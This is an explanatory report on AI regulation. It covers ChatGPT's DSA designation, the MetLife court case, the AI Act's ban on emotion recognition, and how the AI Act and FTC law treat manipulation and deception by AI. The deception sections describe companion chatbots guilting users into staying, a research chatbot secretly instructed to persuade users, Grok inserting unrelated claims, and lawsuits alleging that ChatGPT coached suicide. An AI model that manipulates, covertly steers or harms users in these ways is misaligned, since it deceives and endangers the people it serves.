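On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users over the six months to March 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these are only a fraction of all ChatGPT users. OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission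 Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the conversational part. The label "platform" would have brought the protection from liability that hosts have for content stored by others, as long as the hosts don't know it is illegal. But that label would have fit poorly, because most of ChatGPT's output comes from OpenAI's own model, much as Zalando's descriptions of its own stock come from Zalando.

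Retrieval and conversation are hard to separate because one answer can mix text from web pages with text the model produced unaided. OpenAI had a separate figure for search. Without it, the Commission could have followed the *Zalando* ruling and counted every user. With 159 million users, the designation would be the same, but the fee might differ.

The DSA's duties overlap with those that the AI Act places on the provider of the underlying model. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model embedded in a designated service is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA does not cover.

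### MetLife and the unexplained change of mind

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if two-thirds of its voting members, including the chair, agree. The statute allows this if the company's distress, or its size, interconnectedness or mix of activities, could threaten the country's financial stability.

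In 2012 the Council published guidance on how it would decide. It would start with companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and exceeded one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. It would then examine six factors. Size, interconnectedness and the availability of substitutes would show how much damage a company's failure could do. Debt levels, the risk of running short of cash and existing supervision would show how vulnerable the company was to distress.

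The Council designated MetLife, the largest American life insurer, in December 2014. It assumed that MetLife was in severe distress and examined the consequences without assessing how likely that distress was. MetLife sued, and in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down the designation as arbitrary and capricious, the usual ground in American law for overturning a badly reasoned agency decision.

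Collyer found two departures from the guidance. The Council had promised to consider a company's vulnerability but did not. It had also said that a threat to stability meant damage severe enough to hurt the broader economy, but in MetLife's case it added up what other firms might lose without estimating their real losses or showing that these would destabilise the market. An American agency may change its policy, but it must acknowledge the change and give reasons, and the Council denied that it had changed its policy.

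The Council's third fault was refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The statute required it to weigh any other risk-related factors it considered "appropriate". A year earlier, in *Michigan v. EPA*, the Supreme Court had held that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" must give cost some consideration. Collyer applied the same reasoning. MetLife also linked cost to risk, arguing that an expensive regime could weaken the company.

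The government appealed, but after a change of administration the Council and MetLife agreed to drop the case in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on Collyer's reasoning. The Council had designated three other companies that were not banks or market utilities. It released General Electric's finance arm in 2016, after the company had sold much of the business and become far less risky, and had released the insurers AIG and Prudential by October 2018. In 2019 the Council adopted new guidance that required it to estimate both the likelihood of distress and the costs and benefits of designation. It removed both requirements in 2023, this time acknowledging the change and giving reasons.

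### Arguments open to an AI developer

Legislators set the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, as they set the DSA's threshold of 45 million users. If the Commission instead designated a model under Annex XIII, it would be relying on its own judgment. That would make the decision more like the designation of MetLife and easier to challenge in court.

The argument that the threshold is an arbitrary number failed for Amazon and would probably fail again. The AI Act is milder than the DSA because a developer can try to rebut the presumption. But the judges in *Amazon* could link 45 million users directly to the number of people at risk, while compute has no such direct link to harm. Evidence from efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3 may come too late to count against the Act itself, because EU judges assess a measure by the facts when it was adopted. The General Court repeated this principle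 in June 2026 in a case about Meta, according to PwC's *Digital Markets Act*.

TikTok's argument that the Commission used the wrong legal instrument could be adapted to the counting of compute. The AI Act lets the Commission set calculation methods in a delegated act, but it put its formulas in guidelines. A developer just above the 10²⁵ threshold could argue that officials had applied a general rule that Parliament never had the chance to block. The comparison is imperfect because the DSA required a delegated act for the fee method, while the AI Act only permits one, and for the purpose of technical documentation. The argument would be stronger if the AI Office began designating every model above a certain benchmark score, since Article 51 provides for new benchmarks through delegated acts.

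EU law has a rule similar to the one the Council broke by departing from its own guidance. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules of conduct, and may breach equal treatment or legitimate expectations if it departs from them. If the Commission designated the protein model ESM3, as some researchers want, while its guidelines still tied generality to human language, the model's developer, EvolutionaryScale, could cite those guidelines against the Commission. The Commission would be safer if it revised them first.

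It would also need to explain why the model belongs in the category. In the June 2026 case, the General Court upheld the designation of Meta's Messenger as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act but annulled Facebook Marketplace's designation. PwC attributes the annulment to an error of law in how the Commission had classified the service, while Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta* (2026) attributes it to inadequate justification. Meta gained little in practice, because the Commission had withdrawn Marketplace's status a year earlier.

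Arguments about cost helped MetLife but not Amazon. The difference is partly legal, since Collyer relied on the word "appropriate" in an American statute, and Annex XIII does not list the cost of compliance among its criteria. But the Commission's individual decisions must also be proportionate, and a small developer facing duties designed for the largest laboratories would have a better case than Amazon did if it submitted an estimate of its costs, which Amazon did not.

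## Emotion recognition and its disputed scientific basis

EU legislators were unsure whether AI could recognise emotions at all, whereas they knew that large platforms and advanced AI models existed and only had to decide how to identify them. In recital 44 of the AI Act, they expressed "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that try to recognise emotions, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person does not always express them the same way. They still had to define the technology to ban it in some places and regulate it in others.

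### Where the AI Act bans emotion recognition

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that "infer emotions" in workplaces and educational institutions, unless they serve medical or safety purposes. The ban has applied since February 2025, and a breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) defines both settings broadly, including job interviews and volunteer work in "workplace" and admissions tests in "education". A school may not require its students to use a language app that infers emotions, although an adult may choose to use one.

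The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. Medical use means therapy with a certified medical device, so an employer can't use emotion recognition to monitor general stress or look for burnout. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer may measure stress if it creates a specific danger, as it might among people handling hazardous chemicals, but may not reuse the data to judge their performance.

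Elsewhere, emotion recognition is generally legal but classified as high-risk, and the high-risk duties start in December 2027. Deployers must also tell people when a system is being used to infer their emotions, except in some lawful uses against crime. That duty has applied since August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the 2026 amendments did not postpone it.

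Legislators singled out work and education because employees and students have little power to refuse. Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, calls the Act's approach a "dangerous reversal of the precautionary principle" because it casts doubt on the whole technology but bans only a few uses. The argument from unequal power also applies to police stations and borders, where people have even less choice. Marda and Jakubowska, of the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, consider emotion recognition pseudo-scientific and have criticised EU spending on surveillance technology at borders. One such project, iBorderCtrl, tested automated lie detection on travellers. The EU's top court refused access to the project's documents in 2023 to protect commercial interests, according to Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition*.

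### What a face reveals

Many emotion-recognition products rely on basic-emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman developed from the 1960s. According to this theory, anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear and surprise each have a characteristic facial expression shared by people everywhere. Ekman showed posed photographs to people in several countries, including isolated communities in Papua New Guinea, and found that they mostly matched the same faces with the same emotions.

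Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues challenged the theory in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of more than 1,000 published findings. They examined whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion, whether that face is specific to the emotion, and whether the pattern generalises across cultures and situations. EU legislators seem to have borrowed this vocabulary in recital 44, which lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as shortcomings.

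Angry people scowl only about 25% of the time on average, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. They may also cry, smile or widen their eyes, and people who are not angry also scowl, for example when concentrating. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives a later estimate of about 35% for people in urban cultures.

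Suppose that an employee is angry 5% of the time, and scowls 25% of the time when angry and 10% of the time otherwise. Even if a camera detects every scowl perfectly, the probability that a scowling employee is angry is only

0.05 × 0.25 ÷ (0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 12%.

With the later estimate of 35%, the result rises to about 16%. The error comes from the weak link between scowling and anger, so a better camera would not reduce it. Barrett and her co-authors accept that software may detect facial movements but say it does not detect their psychological meaning, according to Technology Networks' *Facial Expression Analysis Tells Us Little About Emotion*.

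The theory still has defenders. In 2021 Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries, and found that sixteen facial expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world. But the network was trained on people's judgments of faces, so the study did not show what the people in the videos felt. *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*, in Northeastern Global News, describes another study, in which Barrett and other researchers used machine learning to analyse photographs of actors. The actors used many different expressions to portray the same emotion, and similar expressions did not reliably portray the same one.

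Current AI systems can combine facial expressions with tone of voice, words and the surrounding scene, so evidence about faces alone does not show how well they work. They may well do better than systems that use only faces. But to train and test them, developers need examples labeled with the correct emotion, and what an observer thinks a person feels can differ from what the person reports feeling.

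### The lines in the Commission's guidelines

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes the detection of obvious expressions and gestures, unless someone uses them to infer an emotion. The European Commission applies these limits to the ban.

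| Outside the ban | Inside the ban |
|---|---|
| Counting how often a news presenter smiles | Concluding from the lack of a smile that an employee is unhappy |
| Detecting a pilot's fatigue | Measuring employees' boredom, unless it creates a specific danger |
| Judging the tone of an article from its words | Inferring an employee's emotions from the way they type |
| Tracking where a student looks during an online exam | Inferring from the same recording that the student is anxious |
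| Detecting anger in a customer's voice | Detecting anger in an employee's voice |

The Commission wants "emotion" read widely, and it warns companies against avoiding the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude".

### A driver-fatigue camera

A camera in a lorry can measure how long the driver's eyes stay closed and sound an alarm if the driver seems drowsy. The rules on emotion recognition do not apply to this camera because fatigue is a physical state, so it needs no safety exception. If the manufacturer used the same eyelid measurements to report boredom, the camera would need the exception.

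Fatigue is easier to verify than most emotions. Researchers can check whether drivers flagged as drowsy by a camera also react more slowly, but there is no comparable test for contempt or embarrassment. That reason for treating fatigue differently from emotions doesn't apply to pain, which doctors mostly assess by asking the patient. The Act classifies pain as purely physical, but the International Association for the Study of Pain defines it as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience".

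Products that measure "attention" or "engagement" are harder to classify. Many psychologists would call attention a cognitive process, and recital 18 does not list it among the emotions. The European Commission nevertheless says in its guidelines that a school may not use an emotion recognition system to infer students' "interest and attention". Under the guidelines, a company therefore cannot avoid the ban by saying that its product measures attention, but it could still argue in court that attention is not an emotion.

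A company could also report only what the camera observes, such as that a student looked at the screen for 62% of the lesson, and leave the teacher to decide whether the student was bored. In *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, Bird & Bird takes the view that gaze-tracking systems should fall outside the definition. The recital still covers observations used to infer emotions, but Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer them, and here the teacher makes the inference, though the student may not notice much difference.

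### Voice analysis in a call centre

A call centre may analyse customers' voices to help employees cope with angry callers, but it may not track the employees' own emotions. The European Commission makes one exception for staff, allowing emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results never reach the human resources department or affect the working relationship. This use may be harmless, but Article 5(1)(f) has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons.

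Budapest Bank used voice analysis before the Act existed. It recorded every customer-service call, and each night its software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated callers' emotional state, according to the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The software ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees chose whom to call back. The bank did not tell customers about the analysis or give them a way to object.

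Hungary's data protection authority fined the bank 250 million forints, or about €650,000, in February 2022 and ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions unless the analysis complied with the GDPR. A court later upheld the decision, according to Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). The bank's main breaches were keeping the analysis secret, denying customers the right to object and having safeguards that it did not apply in practice. None of these breaches depended on whether the software could recognise anger.

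Under the AI Act, a bank may analyse callers' emotions if it tells them and meets the high-risk requirements once they apply. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* notes that Budapest Bank also used the results to rate the quality of its employees' work. An employee who handles complaints could get a bad rating under such a system because callers are angry. The Commission's guidelines do not address employers that rate staff by their callers' emotions. Because the system infers only the customers' emotions, it probably avoids the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, although the Act separately treats systems that evaluate workers as high-risk.

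A call centre could also transcribe its employees' calls and analyse only the words. It would lose information from the tone of voice, but it could argue that it no longer used biometric data.

### Sentiment analysis of staff messages

The Italian start-up Myndoor makes a plug-in that analyses employees' messages in the chat programs Slack and Teams, estimates how stressed they are and offers suggestions. Employers buy it, and each employee decides whether to use it. The plug-in reads only text, so it should fall outside the ban under the Commission's guidelines. Italy's data protection authority cited the ban anyway when it issued a formal warning to Myndoor in May 2026.

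Italy's data protection authority objected to a weekly report that gave employers a combined stress level for their staff if at least ten employees were using the plug-in. Only one company had received such a report, and that company could not identify anyone from it, according to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026). The authority feared that other employers might be able to identify employees from the figures, and it issued a warning without a fine. The provisions listed in the warning come from the GDPR and Italy's data protection code, according to PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026).

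Italian employment law was a firmer basis for the decision than the AI Act. The Italian law bars employers from collecting information that is irrelevant to the job, and the authority considered employees' emotional state irrelevant. The rule applies whether the information comes from a voice or a sentence, and whether or not it is correct. The AI Act allows member states to keep laws that protect workers better than it does.

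### The limit to biometric data

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data or use the defined term "emotion recognition system", which appears in the high-risk and disclosure rules. The European Commission nevertheless reads the ban as limited to biometric data, so that all these rules have a similar scope. Recital 44 gives this reading some support, because it refers to biometric data when it describes the danger of discrimination. A possible further argument for the limit is that people choose their words more freely than their tone of voice or heart rate.

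Critics of the limit can reply that legislators had a defined term available and chose other words, which usually suggests a different meaning. Consistency is also a weak argument, since legislators may well have wanted to protect employees more than customers. Employees may be no more able to refuse analysis of their messages than of their faces, and a false report about their mood could harm them in either case. The wording of the article favours the critics, but the recital favours the Commission, so the Court of Justice could plausibly decide either way.

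California's wider rule, Assembly Bill 1883, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict employees' emotional states, according to *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026). The bill defines surveillance tools to include those that collect communications, so it covers employers that analyse staff messages. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) reported on 1 October that the governor had signed the ban that week. The maximum civil penalty is $500 per violation, though courts can add punitive damages.

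### Whether a system that does not work can infer emotions

A company could use the doubts in recital 44 as a defence, arguing that nobody can infer emotions from a face, that its product therefore does not infer them, and that the ban does not apply. In Denmark, it could quote the regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, whose guide to the ban, *Forbudt brug af AI*, states that AI cannot reliably infer people's emotions from data.

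The defence that a system cannot accurately infer emotions should fail, because an inference can be wrong. A detective who concludes from a suspect's nervousness that the suspect is guilty has inferred guilt, even if the suspect is innocent. The Act also defines these systems by their purpose, not their success. A European Commission footnote complicates this slightly by suggesting that a product is covered when it goes on sale if the technology is "capable of inferring emotions". If "capable" meant accurate, the ban would exclude the least accurate products, so it is more sensible to read the word as meaning that the system can produce an output that attributes an emotion to someone.

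Bird & Bird suggests the Act may be aimed at the claim that software can read people's minds. If so, a company's advertising would be important evidence, as it was in the Tesla case. But a company could remove the word "happiness" from its brochure, sell a "smile index" instead and let customers interpret it.

Because the ban depends on purpose, authorities can enforce it without deciding whether Ekman or Barrett is right. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, which enforces this ban in Denmark, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices. The inspections included the telemarketing industry. As of December 2026, no fines under Article 5(1)(f) were known.

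The high-risk rules will be harder to apply without taking a side in the scientific dispute. Providers will have to ensure that their emotion recognition systems are appropriately accurate and tell deployers how accurate they are. A provider could compare its system's results with the judgments of people who watched the same videos, or with what the people in the videos said they felt. A system for shops might agree with observers 90% of the time but with customers' own reports only 40% of the time. Its provider would prefer to publish the first figure, although the second is closer to what the system is marketed as measuring. If regulators insisted on the second, many systems might be too inaccurate to sell, and the accuracy requirement would then have much the same effect as the wider ban that critics wanted.

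## Deception and manipulation of people

Buyers of an emotion recognition system might reasonably feel deceived if its provider advertised only the higher of two accuracy figures. EU and American law both prohibit deception involving AI but test for it differently. An authority applying the AI Act's ban must show that a system distorted people's behaviour, or was meant to, and that serious harm was at least likely. An American regulator usually needs to show only that a company was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them.

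### The conditions in Article 5(1)(a)

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans systems that manipulate or deceive people into harmful decisions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts four conditions in the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, plus a causal link that the Commission discusses separately. An authority has to establish all of them:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
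- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.
- There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

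The Act does not define the three kinds of technique, so the Commission had to define them. Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, such as an image that flashes too briefly for the viewer to notice. Manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a situation that makes someone easier to influence. Deceptive techniques undermine a person's free choice in ways the person does not notice. CMS cites the guidelines' example of a chatbot that impersonates a friend. The ban also covers techniques that people recognise but cannot resist.

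The evidence for subliminal influence is weak. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised sales of popcorn and cola by flashing messages during a film, but he later admitted he had too little data to show anything. Later experiments have mostly found small effects, such as making thirsty people more likely to choose a particular drink. A company that meant to manipulate people could therefore escape the ban if its flashed images did nothing, because harm would not be reasonably likely.

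The guidelines apply the ban to systems that manipulate people without their provider intending it, although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must intend the manipulation. The European Parliament had widened the Commission's original proposal so that a distorting effect is enough. The Commission makes an exception if the effect is incidental and the provider took appropriate steps to prevent it. The question of intent matters for chatbots because a model trained to keep conversations going may learn to manipulate people without anyone asking it to. Its developer could still argue in court that a technique without a purpose is not "purposefully manipulative". The ban does not cover false answers that a model produces by mistake if the provider has warned users that they may occur.

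Ordinary advertising also tries to change decisions, so the Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion. A system may appeal to people's emotions if it is transparent and gives accurate information. For example, a music service may use emotion recognition to suggest songs that suit a listener's mood, as long as it avoids playing too many depressing ones. According to the law firm Wiggin, the relevant factors include how transparent the system is and whether it is designed to undermine people's autonomy.

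The Commission interprets "material distortion" much as EU consumer law does. Under the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to influence the average consumer's decision about a purchase. This standard is less helpful when an AI system writes a different message for each person, because a message designed for one anxious user might have no effect on most people.

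### A companion chatbot that discourages users from leaving

Some companies sell chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined how six popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to fourteen times. Participants stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves.

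Suppose one of these chatbots answers "I'm going to bed" with "I'll be so lonely without you". The company sells the app in the EU, which meets the first condition.

The message is probably manipulative, since it exploits the user's attachment to the character. It is not subliminal, because the user can read it. It might also be deceptive, but the company could argue that its customers know the character's loneliness is fictional. The company acted purposefully if staff chose the message because it kept people online, but if the model learned to send such messages in training, the authority would have to rely on the Commission's view that no intent is needed.

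The user meant to leave and stayed, so their behaviour changed somewhat. It is harder to say that the message impaired an informed decision, because the user knew what time it was and could have closed the app. The Commission also requires a substantial impact on behaviour. Ten extra minutes on one evening would hardly qualify, but staying until 3 a.m. every night might.

The ban covers physical, psychological and financial harm. To decide whether the harm is significant, the Commission considers its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, the vulnerability of those affected, and cumulative effects. Losing sleep for one night is not significant harm, but losing it for months could be, especially if the user also withdraws from friends or spends more than they can afford.

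The causal link may be the hardest to establish. Lonely people are probably more likely to use a companion chatbot heavily, so heavy users could be in poor mental health even if the farewell messages had no effect. Under the guidelines, the authority only has to show a plausible link, which makes its task easier. The company may also have better evidence, because software companies routinely show different messages to randomly chosen users and record who stays longer.

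The chatbot is therefore probably lawful for most adult users, although an authority could easily prove that it uses a manipulative technique. A separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, but it does not list loneliness. If the company aimed the chatbot at teenagers, the authority could use this ban without proving a manipulative technique. It would still have to show material distortion and significant harm, but the Commission considers some risks unacceptable for children that might be acceptable for adults.

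### Whether anyone can measure material distortion

To establish material distortion, an authority has to know what people would have decided without the technique. Nobody can observe this for an individual user, but an experiment can estimate it for a group by exposing a randomly chosen subset to the technique and comparing their decisions with those of the rest.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. In the first two experiments, AI raised agreement by about 14 points compared with the control group. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it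 by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional fundraisers increased it by 7 pence.

These effects are large, but they do not show manipulation. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade people with information, and its advantage seems to come from how much it gave them. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A chatbot that changes many minds with accurate facts is doing what the Commission calls lawful persuasion, so regulators cannot use the size of an effect to distinguish persuasion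 from manipulation.

Accuracy is a better guide, but users are poor judges of it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. An authority that relied on users' complaints would therefore miss much of the deception, so it would need to check the facts itself.

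The result also depends on when it is measured. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A temporary change of opinion may do little harm unless the person votes or spends money before it fades.

In these experiments, the researchers set up every persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot app, had American voters use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants had an unmodified chatbot,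 and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade its users. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Its arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. A company might achieve more with blunter instructions or a model trained to persuade. But even with this restrained chatbot, users were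 slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

An authority therefore can't establish material distortion just by testing a model in a laboratory, because the effect depends heavily on how often users encounter the technique. The Commission has not said how large a change must be or how many members of a group it must affect. If the estimate of 1 percentage point were right, a chatbot with ten million users could change the position of 100,000 people, although its influence on a typical user would be minor.

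Neither experiment measured whether people's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. An authority could come closer to measuring this by adding a third group that gets the same arguments from a chatbot that openly states its aim. If the covert version changed more decisions than the open one, the concealment would explain the difference. For the companion chatbot, researchers could compare a guilt-inducing farewell with an honest invitation to stay. Someone would still have to decide how big a difference counts as "material".

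Covert political persuasion might fall outside Article 5(1)(a) even if it had a large effect. A voter persuaded to support basic income, for example, has not obviously suffered physical, psychological or financial harm. Providers that signed the Code of Practice must still examine such persuasion as a possible case of harmful manipulation.

### When it is obvious that a chatbot is a machine

The participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment knew that they were using an AI chatbot, but they could not tell from this what its instructions were. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people are informed that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious in the circumstances to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Article 50 does not require providers to tell people what the chatbot's instructions are.

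The Court of Justice used nearly the same words to describe the average consumer in *Gut Springenheide* (1998), a case about egg labels. It held that national judges can usually decide how such a person would understand a label, though they may order a survey if they find this difficult. The test therefore mainly concerns what people ought to notice, and no fixed percentage of users has to recognise that they are dealing with a machine.

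An app sold as an "AI girlfriend" would normally pass, but a voice agent that phones patients on behalf of a dentist would pass only if it introduced itself as AI. People often struggle to tell from the conversation alone whether they are talking to an AI. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that participants in five-minute text conversations judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when the model was told to play a particular character.

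The results of this test will change as AI changes. AI becomes harder to recognize from its words as it gets better at imitating people, but as more companies use it to answer the phone, a well-informed caller may come to expect it. A provider can easily avoid the uncertainty by telling everyone that they are talking to an AI.

### Deception under American law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Spencer Fane, a law firm, traces the test for deception to a policy statement that the FTC issued in 1983. The FTC must show

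- a representation, omission or practice
- that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and
- that is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's decisions about the product.

The FTC does not have to prove that a particular person was deceived, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes. It also does not need to show significant harm. But the test depends on what consumers believe, so the companion chatbot's farewell message is not deceptive if no reasonable customer believes that the chatbot is lonely. The FTC would have a better case if the company advertised the app as good for users' mental health while choosing messages that kept them awake. The agency could also call the practice unfair, but it would then have to prove substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits.

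The test is easiest to apply when a company gives a number. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general text, because it had been developed to classify academic writing. The percentage was a representation, the lower test result made it misleading, and accuracy was presumably the reason to buy the product. The FTC did not need to define "accurate" because it could hold Workado to the advertised figure.

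Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) wrote in March that none of the FTC's consumer protection cases on AI appeared to have reached a decision on the merits. Courts have therefore said little about how the test applies to AI.

Safety claims are harder to check than a claimed percentage. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general accused the company of claiming that ChatGPT was safe while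 the chatbot coached people to commit suicide.

The states suing OpenAI rely on their own consumer protection laws (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026), so the details of the test may vary by state. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

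Materiality should be the easiest point for the states, since parents care whether a product is safe for their children. The parties are more likely to dispute what "safe" led people to expect. A reasonable parent might take it to mean that serious harm is very rare, or that the chatbot will never encourage suicide. American courts often treat vague praise as sales talk that nobody relies on, so the states will do better with specific promises about safeguards, or with evidence that OpenAI hid a danger it knew about. As with Tesla's product names, the judges may also have to decide whether warnings elsewhere corrected a misleading impression.

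The eight courts could each give a different answer, or none if OpenAI settles. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

The FTC is also investigating AI companies. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. To bring a deception case over an incident, the FTC would have to compare it with what the company had told its customers, for example about how it tests and contains its models.

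### "Truthful outputs" and state law

In the Workado case, the alleged deception was an exaggerated claim about what an AI product could do. The federal government now wants to apply the same law to companies that adjust their models' answers. Inside Privacy describes this as a departure from the FTC's earlier AI initiatives.

The change began with Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. According to Tech Policy Press, the order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC published a draft policy statement on 1 July 2026, more than three months late, and took comments until 31 July. No final version was known as of early December.

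The FTC argues that consumers expect AI systems to aim for truth and accuracy because companies have marketed them as giving the best answers they can. It cites that marketing as evidence, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. A company that secretly steers its model towards another goal is therefore likely to deceive consumers, the FTC argues. Spencer Fane lists the FTC's examples, which include fitting factual answers to an ideology, building in "equity" goals and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users.

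The FTC adds that a company cannot defend itself by saying that a state law required the steering, because federal law overrides state laws that force companies to deceive people. In its announcement, the FTC named Colorado's AI Act as a law that appears to make companies change their models' output to serve the state's "ideological objectives".

This argument is fairly strong for hidden political instructions. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, which users had no reason to expect. The covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment was similar, and its users were less willing to keep using it, which suggests that such steering would be material to customers. If such a chatbot changed hardly anyone's opinion, the company selling it could still break American law,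 but the AI Act's ban would probably not apply.

The argument is weaker when applied to laws against discrimination. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general object that AI output is never neutral, because developers choose the training data and adjust the model throughout its development. They also say that correcting a bias need not make a model less accurate, and that consumers expect products to comply with the law. Arizona's attorney general, one of the 20, later joined the suits against OpenAI.

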